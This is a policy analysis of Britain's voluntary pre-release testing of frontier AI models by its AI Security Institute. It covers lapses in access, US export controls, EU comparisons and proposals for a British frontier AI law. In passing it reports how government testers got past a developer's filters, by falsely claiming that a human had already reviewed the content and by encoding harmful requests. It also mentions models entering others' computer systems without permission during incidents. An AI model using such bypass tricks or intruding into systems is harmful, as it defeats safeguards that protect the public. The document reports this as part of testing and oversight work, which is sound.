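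Britain has no comparable legal claim on the developer, but AISI can download the model and test it without permission. Like anyone else, it can also remove the safeguards. AISI depends on a company's goodwill to test a closed model, but may get access early. If the developer of an open-weight model doesn't cooperate, AISI can still test the model, but only after its release, when it is too late to prevent it.

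The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants stronger safeguards before irreversible releases of this kind. It notes that Chinese developers are producing more and more open-weight models, which are easy to adopt and difficult to control once released. It also describes American and Chinese developers as beyond the UK's jurisdiction. Their headquarters are, but the AI Act shows that a law can apply to foreign companies that sell in the market it covers. A similar British law would give the UK more power over an American company with British customers than over a Chinese one that gives its model away.

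### A developer that refuses to cooperate

An American developer that refused to let AISI test its model before release would break no British law. Ministers could criticise it publicly, and AISI could test the released version as any other customer could, with the filters on. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that in 2024 a committee of MPs asked the next government to name any developers that had refused early access.

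In the EU, the Commission could fine the developer for withholding documents or access, and could eventually have the model withdrawn. These powers are much stronger than Britain's, but they take time to use. The Commission has to make formal requests, consider the replies and be ready to defend its decision in court. Meanwhile, the developer could keep the model on sale unless the Commission restricted it. The developer could also leave the EU market, but it would lose customers and Europeans would lose access to the model.

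Refusing to give AISI access to a model before release would not break EU law either. The Code requires outside evaluations in most cases, but the evaluators do not have to work for a government. A developer could therefore meet all its EU duties and still release a model that no government had tested.

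## Has voluntary access held up?

In Britain, officials see an unreleased model only if its developer offers it. After a slow start, the leading American developers were mostly offering theirs by the summer of 2026. In September the White House asked two of them to withhold new models from AISI, and British access broke down for several weeks.

Voluntary testing can fail in at least three ways. AISI may not get access to a model, or may receive it too late or in the wrong version to test it properly. The tests may not cover the harm that the model later causes. Or AISI may find a serious weakness, and the developer may release the model without fixing it.

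### What AISI has gained

The best evidence of early access is Narayan's assurance to MPs on 8 July 2026 that AISI had evaluated all the recent core models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026), a minister had told the House of Lords three weeks earlier that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before their release. A peer in the same debate described Fable as Mythos with guardrails.

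AISI had also examined Claude Mythos Preview that spring. If Narayan was right that no other country outside the United States could evaluate the three companies' closed models before deployment, AISI was the only non-US government body with early access to the model. In May the minister had made a slightly weaker claim, that AISI was "one of the only labs in the world" to have engaged with all the frontier companies before deployment (Hansard, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 2026).

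This position lets AISI compare competitors' models. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that AISI found in the spring that models from both Anthropic and OpenAI could complete its simulated attack on a company network much faster than a skilled human. Neither company could easily have made that comparison itself, because each has full access only to its own models.

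Early access does little good unless developers act on the test results. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) cites the government's annual accounts and credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests. That figure covers only problems found, so some may have remained when the models went on sale.

The best public evidence of repairs is still two accounts that Anthropic and OpenAI published in September 2025. Anthropic wrote that British and American government testers had got past its filters by falsely stating that a human had already reviewed the content, a weakness it then patched. The testers also found a way to encode harmful requests so that the filters missed them, and Anthropic redesigned its safeguards in response. OpenAI wrote that AISI had sent it more than a dozen vulnerability reports, some of which led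 to engineering fixes.

The companies chose what to publish, and they had little reason to describe cases in which they ignored advice. But the examples are specific, and a company has little to gain from inventing a flaw in its own safeguards. AISI's findings have therefore almost certainly changed some models. How often this happens is unknown, and the general improvement in safeguards since 2023 may be due more to the companies' own work than to AISI's findings.

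### The early promises

Developers gave less access at the start. In April 2024, nearly six months after the Bletchley summit, Politico reported that most of the leading developers had not yet given AISI pre-release access to their models. AISI had announced in February that such testing was under way, but that would have been true even if only one company had taken part.

This was a failure of access, but it is hard to say that anyone broke a promise, because Sunak had announced in 2023 that three companies would give "early or priority access". A company could claim to have given priority access without providing a model before its release. Anthropic and OpenAI had at least partly made up for the slow start by the end of 2024, when AISI published pre-deployment evaluations of a model from each.

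Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind in August 2025 of breaking the promises it made in Seoul, including its commitments to transparency, when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March (MLex's *Google DeepMind accused of breaking AI safety commitments by UK lawmakers*). The company did not publish its account of the model's safety tests until some weeks after the release. Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that AISI was among the outside bodies that had tested Gemini 2.5.

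The parliamentarians objected that the public could not read about the tests when the model came out, and a test by AISI does not address that objection. The company's statement also gave no date for AISI's test, which could have taken place after the release. On the known facts, Google DeepMind reported late to the public, but it is unclear whether it also gave AISI access late.

Later that year Google DeepMind did give AISI its next flagship, Gemini 3, before release. That prompted a parliamentary question in January 2026 about whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same. Narayan declined to answer, but a government might keep such matters confidential even if every company cooperated, so the refusal does not show that any company withheld access. Narayan's assurance in July covered only Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, so it is still unclear whether xAI and Meta have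 given access.

### Grok

The gap in the public record matters most for xAI, whose chatbot Grok produced sexualised images. On 20 May 2026 the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the Commons that AISI's analysis of models before release had not prevented Grok from producing more than 3 million of them. She asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach. Narayan replied that a number of these cases were already illegal and that the government would enforce the law robustly, according to Hansard.

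The main problem here seems to be the scope of AISI's testing. AISI concentrates on dangers such as hacking, biological weapons and loss of control, and a model could do well in all those tests and still make sexual images of real people on request. Better access would not have helped unless AISI had also tested for this.

Access may have failed too. In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Grok* (2026), an MP asked what information the department held on AISI's assessment of the chatbot, and Narayan again declined to give a running commentary. Outsiders so cannot tell whether AISI never saw the relevant version, saw it and missed the problem, or warned xAI without effect. The case is weak evidence against AISI's tests for catastrophic risks, but much stronger evidence that Britain needs other ways to deal with the harms those tests leave out.

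### Short tests and disputed warnings

A developer can also grant access that is too limited to be of much use. Charlie Maynard raised two such cases at the July hearing, transcribed in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). He said AISI had been unable to verify the effectiveness of the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and had produced only interim results for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because it had so little time to test them. Narayan disputed that AISI had failed to evaluate the models, pointed to the safety documents that developers publish with them, and offered the committee further detail.

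Both men could be right, because AISI may have run a wide range of tests on each model without testing the version that customers received. If a developer changes its filters after the test, the results no longer apply to the product on sale. Maynard's examples look like partial failures of access, and nothing in the published memoranda would prevent more of them.

The most serious allegation about follow-up also concerns Fable 5 and Mythos. In the Lords on 16 June, a peer said that AISI had found ways round the safeguards before the launch, including weaknesses that could let users extract instructions for producing dangerous substances. The peer said that Anthropic had released the model "regardless" and that AISI should have a statutory power to delay or prevent such launches. According to the transcript on Westminster Brief, the minister did not dispute this account, but answered that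 AISI had tested the models and that the government had advised companies and regulators on how to protect themselves.

As of December 2025, AISI had got past the safeguards of every system it tested, so a ban on releasing any model with a known weakness might have stopped every launch. The debate over the allegation did not settle the important questions, which are how much skill the attacks required and whether Anthropic had made them harder by the time of the release.

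### Washington steps in

The US government had stronger powers and used them on the same two models. On 12 June, four days before the Lords debate, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on them. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that the department was concerned that users could bypass the models' guardrails. A peer told the Lords that Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to cut off everyone who was not a US citizen. The company withdrew both models worldwide, including for Americans.

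Two weeks later the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to some American companies (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). Both models returned on 1 July. Meanwhile the administration had asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 at first only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed, according to Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*.

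AISI had tested Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before the export controls began, and by 25 July it was using Mythos 5 in its own hacking exercise, so the controls probably did little lasting damage to its work on these models. But British customers lost both models overnight because of a decision Britain had no say in.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business and Trade Committee, told Narayan on 8 July that the United States had "delayed our access to particular advanced models in recent weeks". Narayan did not contest this or say whether the delay had affected AISI, British businesses or both. The minister talked instead about how Britain could gain more influence over the AI supply chain.

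The American intervention also exposed a weakness in the agreements. Britain made them with companies, but the companies were losing control over who could see their models. A developer that wanted to keep its word to AISI could find that its own government objected. Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* called the new American safety reviews "nominally voluntary". By mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026).

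### Can Britain count on its allies?

The day before Byrne questioned Narayan, MPs on another committee published a warning about this dependence. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Science diplomacy* (2026) cited the American limits on Anthropic's models, and later on OpenAI's, as evidence that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for critical technologies. Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026) reported that British scientists risked losing access "at a whim" to AI, space and quantum computing technologies. The committee wanted an overall plan for technological sovereignty. It found that the government had "no coherent strategic framework" for using British science to further its diplomatic and economic goals, according to SCL's *This week’s Tech-law round-up* (2026).

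The committee focused mainly on people who use advanced technology, such as scientists and businesses, rather than on safety testing. But AISI depends on the same companies and foreign government.

Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition* reported that the MPs also criticised ministers for treating sovereignty as leverage. On this view, Britain does not need to make everything itself if it controls some parts of the supply chain that others need. Narayan defended the idea to Byrne as a series of steps in which Britain would first secure enough foreign chips, then buy from a wider range of suppliers, and finally build certain things at home, such as chips for running AI models. The minister expected this to give Britain much more leverage over the next five years. Even if it does, it would have been little help in June, when Anthropic reportedly had less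 than 90 minutes to comply.

Researchers at the University of Oxford's Oxford Martin School told MPs that Britain hosts about 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1%. Foreign cloud providers own most of the rest and run it through a "control plane", the software that manages the machines. The researchers warned that British data centres could become unusable if those providers or their governments restricted access (Oxford Martin School, *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*, 2026).

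They proposed that Britain take control of the computing capacity it needs for critical national functions. They also suggested developing advanced models with countries such as Canada, France, Japan and South Korea, since none of these is likely to reach the frontier alone. Both ideas would reduce the harm to Britain if America cut it off. Neither would give AISI a right to examine an unreleased American model, which is what Britain lost in September.

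### The September breakdown

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 with relaxed safeguards, for approved partners only, according to Kelly (2026) in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Those partners did not include AISI. Jones, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that Anthropic had never before released a model without submitting it to AISI. Anthropic said the model was currently available only to certain American organisations and that it was working with the US government to widen access. AISI tested OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, the same week, so the problem did not yet affect every American developer.

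On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Two days before Politico's report, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

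The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, as Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported. This aim is understandable, because a model that is very good at finding software flaws gives a head start to whoever has it first, and a government will want to repair its own systems before others learn of the flaws. But British hospitals and banks often run the same software as American ones, and the delay gave AISI less time to help them prepare.

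A senior American official also told Politico that the request reflected existing policy for every new frontier model. If so, the policy had not always excluded AISI, which a few months earlier had tested Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before their release.

AISI could still study models that were already on sale to the public, and on 28 September, during the dispute, it published its unfavourable findings about GPT-6 Astra. It could not do the same with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic did not sell to the public. The agreements therefore failed with a model designed for cybersecurity and the life sciences, two fields where AISI's advice matters most.

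The *Telegraph* reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its request and that developers could again give AISI early access (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the reports in Politico and the *Telegraph*. It was probably longer, because AISI had lacked access to Mythos 5.1 since its launch, almost six weeks before the reversal.

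This was a failure of access, though there is no sign that either company wanted to stop cooperating with AISI. The quick reversal is somewhat reassuring because it suggests that the arrangement has supporters on both sides of the Atlantic. But the White House gave Reuters no explanation, so it is hard to judge how long the new position will last. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI can no longer take its privileged access for granted and should develop other kinds of work, such as helping British firms that test AI.

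### How would anyone know that the agreements had failed?

Even perfect access would not close the gap between identifying risks and preventing them. In July, the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, praised AISI's technical ability but attributed this gap to AISI's reliance on the companies' cooperation and its disconnection from regulatory action. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) summarised the findings and the institute's call for a dedicated regulator.

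June's events show that a government can know about a danger without having the power to act on it. Britain had tested Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before their release but could only give advice about them, while the United States took them off the market within hours. The American action was abrupt and may have been excessive.

Ministers have never said what would count as a failure of the voluntary system. In July Narayan described the goal as making Britain "pretty much the best place in the world" for checking models and their risks before deployment. This is a weak standard, because Britain could meet it even if its access shrank, as long as other countries had less.

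Three questions about each frontier model would be more useful: whether AISI received it before release, whether AISI had enough time with the final version, and whether the developer fixed any serious weakness AISI reported. By these standards, voluntary access clearly failed for Mythos 5.1. It seems to have partly failed for GPT-5.5, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, if Maynard's account is correct. There is too little public information about fixes to say how often developers ignore AISI.

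The government's habit of not measuring such things extends beyond frontier AI. In May, the Ada Lovelace Institute complained that policymakers write principles and voluntary commitments but give far less attention to whether these work. That report was about AI in public services (Horton, 2026, *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance*), but the criticism applies equally to the agreements with developers.

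At present the public learns about failures of voluntary access mostly by luck. It found out that AISI had not tested Mythos 5.1 because Anthropic announced that only American organisations had the model and a newspaper followed this up. When asked, the Cabinet Office said only that AISI "continues to collaborate closely" with companies including Anthropic. Stan reported that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, later acknowledged the lack of access. If the model had been less famous and the company less open, the public might never have found out.

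Parliament has had trouble finding out more. On 4 September, Chi Onwurah wrote to ask Narayan whether the government still considered the companies' voluntary commitments sufficient after the Hugging Face intrusion (House of Commons). Three days later, Byrne complained to de Zoete that AISI had left his committee's request for a meeting unconfirmed for almost two months, then proposed a date when MPs would be away (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

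Some of the secrecy is justified, because details of an attack could help criminals and news of an unreleased model could move share prices. Neither reason applies to a list published after each release that shows which models AISI received, in what version and how many days before launch. Publishing this list would not require a new law, and it would have let Parliament check Narayan's assurance in July instead of relying on the minister's word.

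## Would binding rules cost Britain access to AI?

Compulsory tests would burden developers more than a published list of tests, which would require little of them. On 6 December 2026 the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that making tests compulsory could backfire, because Britain might take a legal step and find that it had "lost access to the frontier models", according to Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (2026).

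Companies in the United States and China build the most advanced models, so a British law alone could not slow them down. But it could give them a reason to keep their models out of Britain. Business Quarter reported that Reynolds also said Britain might then lack the technology it needs to deal with the risks. For example, a criminal abroad could use a new model to attack a British hospital that could not use the same model to find its weak points first. Corbett (2026) reported in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* that Reynolds said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks go away.

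The argument treats two kinds of law as one. A law meant to slow AI development would achieve little in Britain because, according to Narayan, none of the three leading Western developers trains its models there. A law requiring tests would be meant to let the government find out what a model can do before people in Britain start using it, and it could succeed without slowing any developer. Reynolds opposed both, and his case against compulsory testing depends entirely on how developers would react.

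If Britain adopts binding rules, AI companies might withhold or delay their products there, a fear Reynolds voiced on the BBC. They might also stop showing unreleased models to AISI. Officials worry that a new regulator would have this effect, according to a *Guardian* report that Constantin cites. Companies might also invest elsewhere, which has been a concern about the frontier AI bill since 2024. The MP Liam Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. This is legally correct, but companies might not accept those terms.

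### Would developers withhold their products?

The EU offers the best evidence, because several well-known AI products arrived there late or not at all.

| Product | First launch | EU launch | Main obstacle in the EU | British launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Data protection law | March 2023 |
| Meta AI, an assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | Data protection law | October 2024 |
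| Llama 3.2 models that process images | September 2024 | Meta did not license them to EU developers | Data protection law | September 2024 |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Competition law | 2024 |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | OpenAI named no specific law | February 2025 |

Google postponed Bard after Ireland's data protection regulator complained that it had too little information about it. Meta paused its assistant when the same regulator asked it to hold off training on Europeans' public posts. Meta also blamed unpredictable regulation when it withheld the Llama models, and the uncertainty was again mainly about training data. Apple objected to the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that makes the largest platforms open their products to rivals. Apple said this could compromise its users' security.

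The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply only in August 2025, after all these launches. Companies may have been nervous about the Act in advance, but they didn't cite it as the obstacle. The table is therefore good evidence that regulation can delay AI products, but not that the AI Act does.

Britain's record doesn't fully support either side. It kept the EU's data protection rules almost unchanged after Brexit and still got Bard four months before the EU, so how regulators apply a law seems to matter as much as its wording. But Britain waited as long as the EU for Sora, even though it had no AI law.

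The Act's duties do not seem to have driven the main developers away. OpenAI released GPT-5 in the EU on 7 August 2025, the same day as elsewhere and five days after the duties began. Most of the large developers signed the Code of Practice and kept selling in the EU, and Meta, which refused to sign, stayed too. Enforcement has been light so far, with the Commission mostly asking questions. A large fine or an order to withdraw a model would show more about how much the companies will tolerate.

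Developers have also accepted some duties at home. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and Anthropic supported it before it passed. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. But none of the three laws requires developers to submit models for government testing before release, which is the duty Reynolds was rejecting. Leaving California to avoid its law would also be harder than leaving Britain, because California has a larger economy and several of the companies are based there.

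Britain has less bargaining power than the EU, with about 69 million people against roughly 450 million, and a developer that would never give up the EU market might give up Britain's for a while. How likely that is depends on what a British law would add to EU requirements. If it required only the documents that companies already write for Brussels, complying would take little extra work. A government test before release would be a new requirement, and a developer could avoid delaying its worldwide launch by releasing the model everywhere else first and in Britain once AISI had finished testing.

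A delay of that kind is more plausible than a permanent boycott, and it would have an economic cost. British organisations mostly get advanced AI through software subscriptions and cloud services, according to Business Quarter, so a late release would affect many industries at once. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee cites OECD estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion to Britain's annual output each year for a decade. If all those gains arrived three months late, output would be lower by a quarter of one year's gain, or at most about £10 billion a year. The true cost would probably be much lower, because businesses would still have the previous models and most take longer than three months to adopt a new one.

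Lord Black told the Lords in June that "big tech will not flee" from proportionate regulation, according to Parallel Parliament. His example was Google, which promised publishers worldwide more control over the use of their work after the Competition and Markets Authority imposed binding rules on its search business. The precedent is useful because Britain acted alone. But Google was protecting an established and very profitable product, whereas a developer deciding when to launch a new model in Britain has less to lose by waiting.

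Medicines offer a closer comparison. Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, made it at the Doha Forum the day before Reynolds spoke, when she called for independent researchers to get access to advanced models before their commercial release. Drug companies accept compulsory approval in Britain, but they too can leave a small market until last. The British medicines regulator has therefore offered a faster route since 2024 for drugs that trusted foreign regulators have already approved. A British AI law could reduce the risk of delay in the same way, by accepting tests and reports that a developer has already produced for the EU or the United States.

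### Why did the EU wait for Mythos?

The Claude Mythos case seems to help Reynolds most. AISI tested Mythos 5 before its release in June 2026. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got the model three months after Anthropic's selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed on 10 September that ENISA was testing it. According to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the negotiations over access lasted five months, which would mean they started around the time Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

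American policy explains part of the wait. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the export controls of 12 June cut ENISA off, while some early testers of the Preview, including the network company Cisco, kept their access. Within two days the Commission responded that such controls "should not be discriminatory", as a Euronews headline put it. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 on 1 July, but ENISA's access was not confirmed for another ten weeks. Regnier credited "constructive engagement" with the company and gave no reason for the delay.

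The AI Act is not a likely reason. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reported that ENISA had already received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI has the same duties under the Act as Anthropic. It is also unclear whether the Act helped. ENISA is separate from the AI Office, and the EU negotiated ENISA's access to Mythos 5. The Commission's power to demand access for evaluations had taken effect in August and may have given it leverage, but Regnier spoke of talks rather than a legal demand.

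Britain still did better than the EU. AISI's early start and technical skill explain the difference better than Britain's lighter rules do, though ministers could credit the rules. Many countries have no law like the AI Act, yet by Narayan's account Britain was the only country outside the United States with early access, so the lack of such a law was not enough to secure it.

Light rules did not guarantee Britain access either. Nine days before the Commission confirmed ENISA's access to Mythos 5, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI.

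### Would AISI lose its early access?

Even if products kept arriving on time, a law meant to guarantee testing could make that testing worse. AISI's findings currently serve as advice to developers, but under a law they could become evidence for a fine or a ban. Developers would then have good reason to hand over only what the law required, perhaps the finished product with its filters on, and to withhold the internal tools and informal explanations that help AISI find weaknesses quickly.

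This objection is serious even if no company leaves Britain. Keeping AISI separate from the regulator would help, but perhaps not enough, since AISI already shares what it learns with regulators such as Ofcom. A company might assume that anything it showed AISI would reach the officials with the power to punish it.

Supervision in the EU has become more formal since August, but Commission officials say OpenAI and Anthropic still told the Commission about the summer's hacking incidents before announcing them. The threat of fines has not ended voluntary contact, although outsiders cannot tell whether the companies now tell the Commission less.

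AISI's findings have also helped both companies fix their safeguards. Few other organisations can do this work, and a developer would be reluctant to give it up, because criminals may later exploit a weakness that AISI did not find.

Lord Young of Acton cited this commercial interest when he argued against regulation in June, using Mythos as his example. If he is right, a legal duty to submit models for testing should be a small burden on companies, and officials have less reason to fear that they would withdraw. Companies can have a strong interest in testing and still withdraw over a law only if they value AISI's advice but would not accept a tester with power over their launch dates. That is quite possible, and it makes a power to block releases much riskier for Britain's access than a duty to submit models for testing.

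The government has not always treated legal powers over foreign developers as hopeless. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), in October it proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. On that description, ministers were asking Parliament for powers to test AI less than two months before Reynolds called compulsory testing counter-productive. The two positions are compatible if ministers mean to keep the powers in reserve, since a company is unlikely to leave over a power that may never be used. But in that case, Britain could take legal powers without losing its access to AI.

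### Would investment go elsewhere?

A law on models sold in Britain would apply wherever their developers put their offices and data centres. A company that moved its researchers from London to Zurich would still have to comply if it kept its British customers. Moving would reduce its obligations only if the law also covered training or research carried out in Britain. Companies choosing a site for a data centre care more about cheap electricity, a quick connection to the grid and planning permission than about AI rules.

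American companies have kept investing in the EU. In November 2025, three months after the duties for general-purpose models began, Google announced plans to invest €5.5 billion in Germany, and Microsoft announced about $10 billion for a data centre project in Portugal. Anthropic said the same month that it would open offices in Paris and Munich. These announcements don't show how much the companies would have invested without the Act, but they are evidence against the idea that binding rules on frontier models make investors leave.

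Young also told the Lords that Britain was third in the world in AI and could lose that place if regulation was heavy-handed. Together with his concern for small companies, this is a good argument against a general AI act. It is a much weaker argument against the narrow law that Labour promised, which would not have covered any small companies.

Supporters of a law reply that regulation can attract business. Lord Holmes told the same debate that telecoms regulation had enabled the British industry to grow. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argues that people and companies will not adopt AI they don't trust, and that Britain could earn money by exporting its expertise in testing. A minister came close to this view in May, telling MPs that "very high standards" were among the best ways to make AI contribute to growth, according to Westminster Brief. These arguments are plausible,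 but none of the people making them estimated the size of the benefits, which would take longer to appear than the harm from a cancelled investment.

### What could Washington do?

The American government could put trade pressure on Britain over a binding AI law, even if the companies were willing to obey it. In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on digital services after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. That August he threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. Britain signed a technology agreement with the United States in September 2025, but by December the United States had suspended it, reportedly out of frustration with other trade disputes, including one over Britain's own digital services tax. Britain is more exposed to such pressure than the EU, which negotiates on trade for 27 countries.

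The EU went ahead with enforcing the AI Act in August 2026 despite American complaints about its digital rules. The US government would also find it hard to object to testing in principle, since it wants to test new models itself. Its request to OpenAI and Anthropic in September was about who should test them first.

That request supports Reynolds's position better than any argument he made on the BBC. Suppose British law had already barred the sale of any frontier model AISI had not tested. While the White House was asking developers to keep new models from AISI, they could not have met the British condition without defying their own government. If AISI had not tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna before their launch that month, British customers would have had to wait for them until the White House withdrew its request. In reality, AISI lost some weeks of testing, but British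 customers did not lose access to the models.

A more flexible law would have avoided this by letting ministers waive the test when a foreign government blocked it. British customers would then have had the models on time, but AISI would have been no better off than without a law.

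## What would a British frontier AI law contain?

Ministers have not said what a frontier AI law would contain, so the detailed proposals come from others. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published the fullest set on 18 November 2026. Its report lists ten gaps in Britain's rules and recommends a remedy for each. Seven of the committee's eleven members are from the governing Labour party.

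Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a much broader AI act with a new regulator, and the Ada Lovelace Institute wants a regulator for AI developers. In the Lords, Lord Tarassenko wants to make AISI an independent statutory body, and Lord Holmes of Richmond wants an act covering every sector. The campaign group ControlAI wants binding rules for the most powerful models. It also supports a bill by the Labour MP Alex Sobel to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

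| Proposal | What would it compel? | Who would act, and how? |
|---|---|---|
| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee | Access to models, independent checks, safety evidence before release, incident reports | Government would decide which risks are acceptable, and the law would include a power to halt deployment |
| Joint Committee on Human Rights | Due diligence, disclosure, prior approval for high-risk systems | A single regulator could block or withdraw systems and punish wrongdoing |
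| Ada Lovelace Institute | Access to models for testing | A dedicated regulator could set conditions for release and intervene after harm |
| Lord Tarassenko | No new duty on developers in his outline | An independent AISI would test and advise, and ministers could ban a model |
| Lord Holmes | Responsible AI officers in businesses, labelling | An AI Authority would coordinate existing regulators |
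| ControlAI and Alex Sobel | An end to work on superintelligence | Britain would ban it and seek an international agreement |

### The ten gaps

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee first heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. It put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and then questioned AISI and senior officials, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The MPs concluded that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access to models, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

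The committee's list starts with defining which harms a frontier AI law should prevent and how much risk is acceptable. Britain has decided neither, and the MPs want the government to do so and to answer to Parliament for its decisions. The EU's Code of Practice names the main dangers but lets companies choose their own thresholds, so official British thresholds would go further.

They would also be hard to apply. Suppose a law required extra safeguards for any model that can take over AISI's simulated company network in at least half of its attempts. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in three out of ten attempts in April, which is consistent with a true success rate of anything from about 7% to 65%, so nobody could have said whether it met the threshold. With 30 successes in 100 attempts, the range would have narrowed to about 21% to 40%, clearly below the threshold. But 100 attempts at up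 to 100 million tokens each could have used 10 billion tokens. A law with such a threshold needs a rule for unclear results, for example that the safeguards apply unless the developer can show that the model falls below it.

**Access to models.** A law giving AISI a right of access would have to specify what the voluntary memoranda leave open, including which version of a model AISI receives, whether its filters are turned off and how long before launch AISI gets it. AISI needs weeks for its fuller tests, but if the law required only "access before release", a developer could comply by handing over the model the evening before launch.

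The EU's AI Office can demand access to a model, but only when it lacks information or wants to investigate a systemic risk. A routine government test before every major release would therefore go beyond EU law. Reynolds, the Business Secretary, thinks Britain could lose its access to the models if it required such tests.

**Independent verification.** AISI's tests can show what a model does, but checking a company's other claims, such as how well it guards the model against theft, requires inspecting the company. The EU's Code already requires outside evaluations unless a company cannot find a suitable evaluator. Britain could leave out that exception only if there were enough qualified evaluators. AISI could not do all the work itself, but it could accredit private firms to do some of it. This would fit the committee's hope that Britain will become a leading exporter of AI assurance, the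 business of checking AI systems for others.

**Safety evidence before release.** The developer would have to present evidence that its model is safe enough, instead of waiting for officials to find a problem. The model reports that companies write for the AI Office contain much of this evidence, but companies can submit them on launch day or later. If a British law required the same report two weeks earlier, companies would have little more to write but would have to finish sooner.

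**Incident reporting** is probably the least burdensome remedy. A company that reports an incident to the AI Office could send AISI a copy without delaying any product's release in Britain. Parliament could also write a clearer rule than the EU's, which leaves doubt about accidents during testing. It could require developers to report whenever one of their models gets into someone else's computer system without permission, whether or not the model is on sale. That rule would have required OpenAI and Anthropic to report the incidents they disclosed in July, provided it covered tests run abroad. It would not help with intrusions that nobody notices.

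A British law could include a **power to stop deployment**, similar to the Commission's existing power to restrict or withdraw a model. It would work well against a closed model, at least in Britain, because the developer can switch off access for British customers. Ministers would need to decide how much evidence justifies an order. Finding a weakness in the safeguards cannot be enough, because AISI usually finds one.

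An order would come too late for an open-weight model because its release cannot be reversed, and the committee treats such releases as a separate gap. The case for compulsory testing before release is therefore stronger for open-weight models than for closed ones. But a developer in China could publish a model without testing it, and people in Britain could download it. The rule would then mostly restrain developers with a business in Britain, which AISI can already talk to.

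The remaining gaps concern what happens inside companies and who pays for damage. The committee wants better controls on training, containment and internal use, where EU law is unclear. It wants better ways to get compensation, on which the EU withdrew its own proposal. It also wants stronger protection for whistleblowers, which could make the other duties easier to enforce because staff often know about a failure before any regulator does. But most of the relevant engineers work in California, where British law can't protect them as easily as it could in the UK.

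The committee suggests combining targeted rules with a general duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models and an international convention, since it does not expect a single statute to do everything. British employers have had a similar general duty since 1974, when Parliament required them to protect their workers as far as is reasonably practicable instead of listing every dangerous machine. A broad duty can cover dangers that nobody foresaw, but a developer could not be sure in advance what would satisfy a court. Detailed rules are more predictable but go out of date faster.

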